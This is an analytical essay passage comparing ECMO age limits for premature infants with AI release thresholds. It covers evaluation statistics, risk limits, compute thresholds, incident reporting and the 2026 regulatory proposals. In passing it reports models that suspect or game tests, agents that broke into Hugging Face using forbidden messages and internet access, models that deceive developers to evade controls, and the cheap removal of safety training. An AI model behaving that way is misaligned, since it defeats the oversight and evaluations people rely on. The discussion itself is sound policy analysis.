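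| ECMO survivors with severe brain injury | Survival needed if the injury is half as bad as death | Survival needed if the injury is as bad as death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 22% |
| 30% | 24% | 29% |
| 50% | 27% | 40% |

The British framework for extremely premature babies in effect uses the last column, because it adds death and severe impairment together. By that standard, ECMO would still be justified if it saved more than 40% of the infants, even if half the survivors had severe injuries. Doctors therefore need to know how many infants survive, and in what condition, before they can decide whether a high haemorrhage rate justifies withholding ECMO.

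### What eight deaths can show

None of the eight premature infants in the Michigan series survived long-term. If the true survival rate on ECMO had been 20%, eight deaths in a row would have happened about 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), and another six infants would have had to die, with no survivors, to bring that probability below 5%. Even with a true survival rate of 31%, eight deaths in a row would have happened about one time in 20. The series proved that these infants had a high haemorrhage rate, but not that ECMO was worse than no ECMO.

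But doctors often have to decide without proof. If a doctor began by considering every survival rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after eight deaths they should think there is only a 13% chance that survival on ECMO is above 20% (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). Withholding ECMO would be the better bet, even before accounting for brain injury.

But the 20% came from other infants. The Michigan doctors had no survival rate for equally ill premature infants who stayed on ventilators, and the answer changes if fewer of them would have lived.

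| Survival without ECMO | Chance of eight deaths if ECMO made no difference | Probability, after eight deaths, that ECMO improves survival |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 13% |
| 10% | 43% | 39% |
| 5% | 66% | 63% |

If only 5% of the infants would have survived on ventilators, ECMO probably improved their chances, although the discount for brain injury could reverse that conclusion. The last column is somewhat biased toward ECMO because the hypothetical doctor starts out expecting half the infants to survive.

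### Applying the rule to a release

A developer can turn the formula round. Let *q* be the probability that releasing a model leads to a disaster that withholding it would have prevented. Let *L* be the loss from that disaster, and *G* the gain from releasing the model if no disaster follows. Release is worthwhile when (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*, or

q < G ÷ (G + L)

If the disaster would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit of release, the developer should withhold the model when the probability of disaster is above about 1 in 1,000. If it would be a million times as large, the limit is about 1 in a million. The benefit of release includes any harm the model would prevent, such as attacks that fail because defenders found the flaws first.

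Someone still has to judge how bad the disaster would be, just as parents have to judge how bad a brain injury would be. Estimating *q* is even harder, because if that kind of disaster has never occurred, a developer's only evidence may be tests in which nothing went wrong.

### Thirty thousand clean tests

If a model fails each of *n* independent tests with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean result is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this 95% upper bound is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to attempts to make AI models misbehave.

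The table shows what the bound would allow if people used the model a million times a day. The first row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | About 1 in 170 | About 5,800 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 1.1 billion | About 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

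In OpenAI's largest safety test of Astra, which replayed 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor never gave Astra the most serious score. The rule of three puts the upper bound at about 1 in 18,000, so the result doesn't rule out 55 such cases in a million tasks. The true rate may be far below that bound, or zero.

Whether 100 failures a day is acceptable depends on what counts as a failure, since 100 garbled answers would be a nuisance but 100 usable sets of instructions for a weapon would be a catastrophe. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the number of uses in the same way, and repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds other cases where the model should have refused, and the broadest also adds gibberish.

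Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 tests or once in 2,000. After 520 clean tests, the probability of the higher rate drops only from 50% to about 43%. Common failures are much easier to rule out. If the two possible rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 458 clean tests cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold. By Kaur's calculation, when the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean tests cannot halve its odds.

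Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence with far fewer attempts. Suppose a team of testers could break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. The same drop would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the 1-in-1,000 example. But if the team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure provides no evidence about whether the model is safe. To learn how often the team breaks each kind, a developer would need to try it on models whose safety is already known.

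### When tests differ from real use

All these bounds assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If an evaluator makes 30,000 prompts by rewording 300 requests, the prompts may provide little more evidence than 300 independent tests, and the bound would be about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

People who want to misuse a model choose their prompts deliberately. If 1 in 10,000 varied prompts gets past the safeguards, someone who automates 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of finding one that works, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The attacker can then reuse or publish the prompt, so a failure that was rare in testing becomes common.

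A prompt may also work only some of the time, because most models choose their words partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that a small Google model, run repeatedly on fixed prompts, failed about 5.5% of the time even at a temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness. An evaluator who tries each prompt once will miss many intermittent failures.

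How people run a model also affects what it can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Performance improved by up to 59% when the models could process 100 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt with few tokens may succeed for an attacker who lets it use more.

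*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to avoid running billions of tests. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then uses the pattern among those probabilities to forecast the worst cases in a much larger number of queries. It can account for increased use, but the paper did not study real queries that differ in kind from the test queries.

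Models that recognise tests are the hardest problem, because more testing doesn't help. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, 30,000 clean results are evidence only of how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Kaur points out that every result then depends on one choice by the model, which limits how much we can learn from all of them together. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in nearly a tenth of OpenAI's replayed tasks, so the bound of 1 in 18,000 is less secure than we would expect from the number of tasks.

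### Numbers from aviation and nuclear power

Even a developer that could estimate the risk would need a limit to compare it with. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the question "How safe is safe enough?" to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed early methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. The paper argues that AI safety frameworks don't answer this question adequately.

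Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. Many accept a one-in-a-million chance per year that an activity kills a given individual. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability is one in a million under British limits for transporting dangerous substances and one in 100 billion under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. A developer looking for a precedent could choose between limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

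The units of a risk threshold matter as much as the number. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight-hour. If a developer applied that limit to each request, a model with a million requests a day could cause a catastrophe about every 1,000 days. Applying it to each year of use would make the limit hundreds of millions of times stricter. Koessler and colleagues therefore want any threshold to specify which harms it covers and over what period. They suggest that 12 months might suit the business cycle, but note that this would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

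The number of separate limits also affects the total risk allowed. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly the old total. An AI company that applied one limit separately to ten dangers could accept ten times that limit overall.

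Aviation and nuclear engineers cannot prove such low probabilities by waiting for accidents either. By the rule of three, showing that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight-hours would take three billion flight-hours without one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how nuclear engineers instead trace possible accidents back to their causes and forward to their consequences. This method works best when engineers know how often each part fails. AI models have no comparable parts with known failure rates, so a developer that adopted the nuclear industry's limit would have much weaker grounds for claiming to meet it.

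To make rough estimates more useful, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) provides a scale on which each level of likelihood is ten times the one below. It gives everyday comparisons, such as tossing 20 heads in a row for odds of about one in a million, and combines likelihood with severity to produce a risk level. Assessors who share a scale can see where they disagree, though their estimates may be no more accurate.

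In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) say developers could account for the uncertainty by comparing the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the average. If the interval includes the threshold, they say, the developer should collect more data. They also want thresholds to leave a margin of safety and argue for setting "good, not perfect" ones now, but they do not propose numerical limits.

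The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out. They also warn about companies that measure only the risk a model adds to what is already available. If each new model added 10% to the existing risk, every release could look minor, yet the total would double after eight.

### A dollar limit for cyberattacks

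Anterola and colleagues give one of the few worked examples with numbers. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the damage from each success. They do this with and without AI, then add up the differences.

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. On that basis, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. The benchmark is $1 billion, a figure that laws in California and New York use to define catastrophic risk. To meet it, restricted access would have to cut the added harm to about 1.5% of what public access would cause (1 ÷ 68 ≈ 0.015).

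This does not mean that 1.5% of users could safely have access, because the risk depends on more than the size of the group. Criminals could push even a small group over the limit by stealing members' accounts, while good vetting and monitoring could keep a large group under it. An auditor checking whether Anthropic's restriction of Mythos to about 200 organisations met this standard would need to know how often vetting admits the wrong people and how often monitoring misses misuse.

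The 1.5% limit is very uncertain. The researchers chose many of the inputs themselves, as illustrations. Estimates of current cybercrime costs range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that range alone would move the limit from about 7% to 0.7%. The $1 billion in the laws refers to a single incident, while the $68 billion is the sum of many crimes over a year. The model also leaves out defenders' use of AI.

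The conclusion about public access is more robust, because even if the $68 billion estimate were 60 times too high, the true figure would still exceed the benchmark. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the researchers' assumptions about how much AI helps attackers. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to calculate a limit.

They also propose a capability threshold for cyberattacks. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the whole 32-step attack within 100 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. To avoid acting on a fluke, the researchers require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, a single success is enough to meet this condition, so it adds no protection against flukes.

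They say this threshold would stand even if their dollar estimates changed. The harm calculation helps explain why the ability matters, but it does not set the threshold.

### Using a risk limit to set a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues want acceptable risk to help determine the capability threshold. For example, suppose a hospital offering ECMO would accept a haemorrhage rate of up to 30%. The illustrative rates based on registry data from the 1990s were 24% for infants born at 34 or 35 weeks and 48% for those born earlier, so the hospital would set its limit at 34 weeks. If it accepted only 20%, the limit would be 36 weeks. Doctors could then apply the limit without estimating each infant's risk, and the hospital would know when new data gave it a reason to change the limit.

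A developer would do the same, using levels of ability instead of weeks. A risk estimate for each release would be unreliable, and it would depend on information that no single organisation has. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about potential attackers and society's weak points.

But a capability threshold can become outdated if attackers multiply or defences improve. Koessler and colleagues therefore also give risk estimates a limited direct role. An estimate above the limit could require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. They also describe a system with two limits, which British safety law introduced and other countries have adopted. Risk above the upper limit is never acceptable. Between the two limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly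 disproportionate" to the benefit.

If risk limits serve only as guidance, a company can ignore them. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company might keep a capability threshold even when its own estimates suggest the threshold is too lax, because the model is very useful or the estimates seem unreliable. Either reason could be sound, but each is also convenient for a company that wants to release its model.

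A published number would at least make that choice visible. Stelling and colleagues argue that without one, a company sets its acceptable level of risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can hardly scrutinise that level. When OpenAI reworded its condition for releasing a Critical model in 2025, outsiders could not tell how much more risk the new wording allowed. If both versions had stated a maximum probability of severe harm, anyone could have compared them.

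## Where the medical and AI cases agree and differ

The same arithmetic can describe withholding ECMO from an infant and withholding an AI model from the public, but the ECMO age limit restricts patients, while a capability threshold restricts a machine. The table compares the age limit with the two main ways of limiting AI.

| | Age limit for ECMO | Capability threshold | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
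| What it limits | Which infants get the treatment | Which models a developer may release, and with what safeguards | Which people may use a given model |
| What the decision depends on | Weeks of pregnancy | Test results | The user's identity and purpose |
| Whom it protects | The infant who is refused | Mostly people who don't use the model | Mostly people who don't use the model |
| Who loses if it is too strict | Infants whom ECMO would have saved | Everyone who would have used the model well | Honest users who fail the vetting or never apply |

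### Limits on users and limits on machines

The ECMO pump would be the same for an infant born at 33 weeks as for one born at 36 weeks, but doctors refuse to use it on the younger infant because the brain is immature. An AI capability threshold depends only on the model and applies equally to all its users. The medical equivalent would be a ban on using certain pumps for anyone.

Restricting who may use a model is closer to the ECMO limit. Anthropic did this when it offered the same weights to the public as Fable 5 and to vetted organisations as Mythos 5. Toh and Jain (2026) propose a general system of this kind in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They argue that debates about release confuse the decision about how capable a model may become with the decision about who may have it.

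The proposed system has three tiers. Anyone could use small models meant for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses would face stricter conditions, such as registration, as models became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and their use would be logged. An independent body would assess each model's ability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, then assign it to the highest tier that any of these indicated. A developer therefore could not get a very capable model into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

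The parallel with ECMO is weaker on the reason for refusing. Doctors withhold ECMO to protect the infant they turn away, while Anthropic turns down an applicant for Mythos to protect everyone else. An applicant can also lie about their purpose, and a thief can take over an honest user's account, risks that don't arise when treating an infant.

Mistakes also add up differently. Suppose vetting wrongly admits one applicant in 1,000. Among 200 organisations, roughly the number with access to Mythos in June, the chance of at least one wrong admission would be 18%. Among 200,000, about 200 would be wrongly admitted, and any of those organisations could harm many people.

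### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Doctors usually know an infant's gestational age before they have to decide about ECMO, and nobody can change it to get a different decision. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has similar advantages. A developer can calculate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as did a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

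Neither number marks a point at which models suddenly become dangerous, just as nothing abrupt happens in the brain at 34 weeks. But the germinal matrix of an infant born at 30 weeks is as fragile today as it was in 1986, whereas a given amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then two years later a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using a ninth of the compute, about 10²⁵ operations, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the new model.

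This may already be happening. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as stating that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often considerably less. A reply suggests that Mythos and Fable probably used more, but that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably did not. If that guess is right, California's threshold misses Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trouble placing below one of its own research thresholds.

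A lower threshold has the opposite problem. Anthropic proposed 10²⁵ FLOPs in the regulatory framework it published in June 2026. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March, objected that this is about a hundredth of what the leading models use and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October, he had similarly complained that a draft bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

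The June framework partly answers this objection. Anthropic (2026) would apply the rules only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That would exempt most start-ups. It would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, which will become easier as training methods improve.

The case for measuring capability directly is that capability is much closer to the danger than compute is. Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense than a compute threshold. Toh and Jain would use compute only as a floor and give more weight to tests of dangerous abilities. But a developer can influence its test results by how hard it tries to draw out a model's abilities, and some dangers have no accepted test. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) includes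 loss of control and self-improving AI among these dangers.

A government could also keep its tests secret. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2 June 2026) directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to the test, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

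Compute and capability tests work best together, with compute used to choose which models to test and the test results used to decide how to handle them. Doctors use gestational age and brain scans in a similar way, except that an infant below the age limit may be excluded without a scan.

### Who is harmed, and who agreed to it

When an infant bleeds on ECMO, the patient harmed is the one the treatment was meant to save, and doctors usually find out within days. They missed many bleeds before bedside ultrasound, but they knew which infants to check. The people harmed by a misused AI model may never have heard of it, and their harm can be harder to trace because attackers have good reason to hide how they wrote an exploit.

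Harm from AI may also come all at once. Suppose a treatment kills one in five of the 1,000 infants who receive it each year. About 200 die every year, and doctors soon notice. Now suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 200,000 people. The average toll is also 200 deaths a year, but there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without a death. A developer waiting for evidence like the Michigan series would probably see a perfect safety record over those ten years, and might loosen its safeguards as a result.

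Whether one infant bleeds also has little bearing on whether another does, but a jailbreak that works on one copy of a model will usually work on all of them because the copies share the same weights.

Consent justifies less in the AI case. Parents who consent to ECMO accept its risks for a child who also stands to benefit. When someone uses an AI model to break into a hospital's records, the patients never agreed to the model's release, and the customers who did agree accepted a risk on other people's behalf. The closest substitute for the victims' consent is a decision by a government they can vote out.

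Liability can make up for some of this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as arguing that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. This would give companies a reason to be careful, but victims would have to show that a model contributed to the harm, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it had paid them all.

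### Whether a release can be undone

Doctors who take an infant off ECMO end the exposure to heparin but cannot undo a bleed. Similarly, a developer that hosts a model on its own computers can cut off a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government's order in June. However, it cannot take back an exploit the model has already written.

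Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which is much harder to reverse. Toh and Jain point out that the developer then loses all of these controls over the downloaded copies. Other people can remove the safeguards, combine the model with others and publish the result. Toh and Jain cite a team that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Users can sometimes do the same to a hosted model through a customisation service, but the provider can detect this and revoke access.

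Tests of the original model therefore reveal little about the altered copies. Before publishing weights, a developer would need to test the model with its safeguards removed and allow for what skilled people might add to it. Staged deployment cannot replace this assessment, because the final stage is permanent. The Michigan doctors could treat 35 infants with ECMO, see which ones bled, and then stop using it on the youngest, but a developer that discovers a danger after publishing weights cannot take them back.

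Downloadable models also have benefits that a hosted model cannot fully match. People can run them privately, adapt them to neglected languages and study them without the developer's permission. In 2024 a US government agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them. Toh and Jain would restrict only the most capable ones, which is reasonable if the potential harm grows with a model's capability while the benefits of openness stay about the same. But keeping one model's weights private achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model a few months later.

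### What an AI registry would need

Doctors could reconsider the age limit because hospitals had pooled records of the infants they treated. AI has no equivalent registry, but some laws now require developers to report serious failures. California's SB 53, which Khan notes is already in force, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. New York and Illinois have passed similar safety laws.

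Anthropic's June framework would create a national duty with the same 15-day deadline. It defines a critical incident as any of the following:

- theft of a model's weights, or malicious tampering with them
- harm on a catastrophic scale
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

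California's definition is similar but narrower, since theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

These definitions would miss some of the most informative failures of 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic. The break-in would count only if the agents' forbidden messages and internet access deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers apparently would not count. The ECMO registry's definition of haemorrhage has a similar weakness. Khan warns that definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no agreed definition of a reportable incident.

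Even with better definitions, incident reports would cover only failures, which is a bigger problem. The ECMO registry also includes infants who did well, and without them nobody could calculate a bleeding rate. An AI registry would need to record how much people used each model, who had access and which safeguards were on. Anthropic wants developers to publish risk reports at least every six months, and these could provide some of that information. But Khan finds that existing laws and voluntary commitments do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so combining the reports would take a lot of work.

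It is also unclear what should count as one case. If each model were a case, ten companies releasing five models a year would need 91 years to match the 4,550 newborns in Hardart and Fackler's study. Serious attempts at misuse would be more useful cases because there are far more of them. For each attempt a developer detected, the registry could record what the person was trying to do, whether the safeguards stopped them and how much the model helped. It would miss undetected attempts, which may be the most successful.

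ELSO has no records of infants who were refused ECMO. To avoid the same gap, an AI registry should also include models that developers withheld. These records would at least show how long each restriction lasted and whether harm followed when a competitor released a similar model.

Outside researchers would also need access to the incident reports, as they have had to ELSO's data. Anthropic would exempt the reports from public records laws, as California does. That protects details an attacker could use, but only the government could analyze the reports unless officials shared the data in a safer form.

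### Who can stop a release

No law forbids ECMO below 34 weeks, but most hospitals follow the limit anyway. It has lasted partly because a hospital loses little by following it, since no competitor gains much by accepting infants who are likely to bleed. An AI company that holds back a model, however, may lose customers to one that doesn't. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

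Amodei also describes a force in the other direction. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Bartlett's seminars spread the ECMO limit in a similar way, but the doctors who attended already agreed on what harm they were trying to avoid. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced AI, so companies that want to copy good practice may not agree on what it is.

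Some politicians would leave the decision to the companies. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called safety a corporate responsibility, and that Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed permission to slow down. Any company can slow down alone, but Anthropic argues against pausing while competitors continue.

Several plans would give the government a larger role.

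| Rule or proposal | Would it bind developers? | Who could stop a release? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own policies | Only while the company keeps them | The company | None fixed |
| Executive order, June 2026 | No | Only the developer | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| OpenAI's plan, June 2026 | Yes | Only the developer | Until the government finishes its tests or runs out of time |
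| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Yes | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | None fixed |
| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | Yes | The government | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successors |

Under the executive order, developers can choose to give the government early access to a model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* says that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for this review, and that the public may wait longer than 30 days because trusted partners usually get the model first. The order rules out any mandatory licence. Sacks praised that restriction, while Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", California Insider reported.

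Ten days later, the government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this made the voluntary scheme voluntary in name only. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at once, but after the preview it waited for officials' approval before the full launch. The administration reportedly finished its detailed framework in early August and did not publish it, whereas doctors can read the ECMO guideline before they override its limit. The think tank accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, but it objects to secret rules with no clear way to appeal, under which officials could give early access to one political party and deny it to the other.

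OpenAI and Anthropic both want mandatory testing but disagree about what should follow a bad result. Khan explains that under OpenAI's plan, the government's evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. The testing would therefore matter only if the agency had enough staff to meet its deadlines. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares advanced models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release that fails safety tests. He previously favoured transparency laws because the risks were too unclear to regulate precisely, and he cites Mythos Preview as evidence that they are now clear enough.

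Anthropic's framework limits that power. The agency could act only on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated research that makes these worse. It might have to go to court first. Under one option, it would have to show that the required reports or reviews were missing or inadequate, or that the developer or an independent evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Its own judgement of the risk would not be enough. This requirement would protect companies from political favouritism. But if the developer and the evaluator both overlooked a danger, the agency could not act on it, even if its own experts had noticed.

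Amodei's November proposal would let the government block training and internal use as well as public release. The 60 to 90 day wait would stop a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, so that people could study the model first. The wait would not delay customers' access. A regulator could extend the wait.

### Regulatory capture and other objections

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape the rules for their own benefit. When Anthropic published its framework in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

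The suspicion is reasonable. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, and Khan describes the requirements in OpenAI's plan as a tollbooth for start-ups that want to join the leading developers. She adds that the company that understands the technology best can influence an agency that keeps updating its standards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, but this is weak evidence against the suspicion because rules that keep out newcomers would benefit all three.

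But a company's interest in a rule does not make the rule wrong. The doctors who first limited ECMO were also its leading practitioners, but their patients' outcomes still justified the limit. The details of a law are better evidence of capture than the motives of its supporters. A large company would find it difficult to exploit a law that exempts small developers, pays evaluators from a common fund and assigns them at random. Anthropic suggests all three, although it presents the common fund and the random assignment only as possibilities.

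Congress could also replace working laws too soon. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state rules on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress passed one before the federal tests existed, developers might face neither set of rules for a time. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The president could veto either version. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to make lighter regulation more likely, which he supports because he thinks heavy rules would sacrifice innovation.

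Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports a waiting period but estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. That estimate is very uncertain and assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. He would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown.

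Anthropic has promised to try a unilateral wait of only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of models for the sake of argument, and even then the waits would add only 84 days in total.
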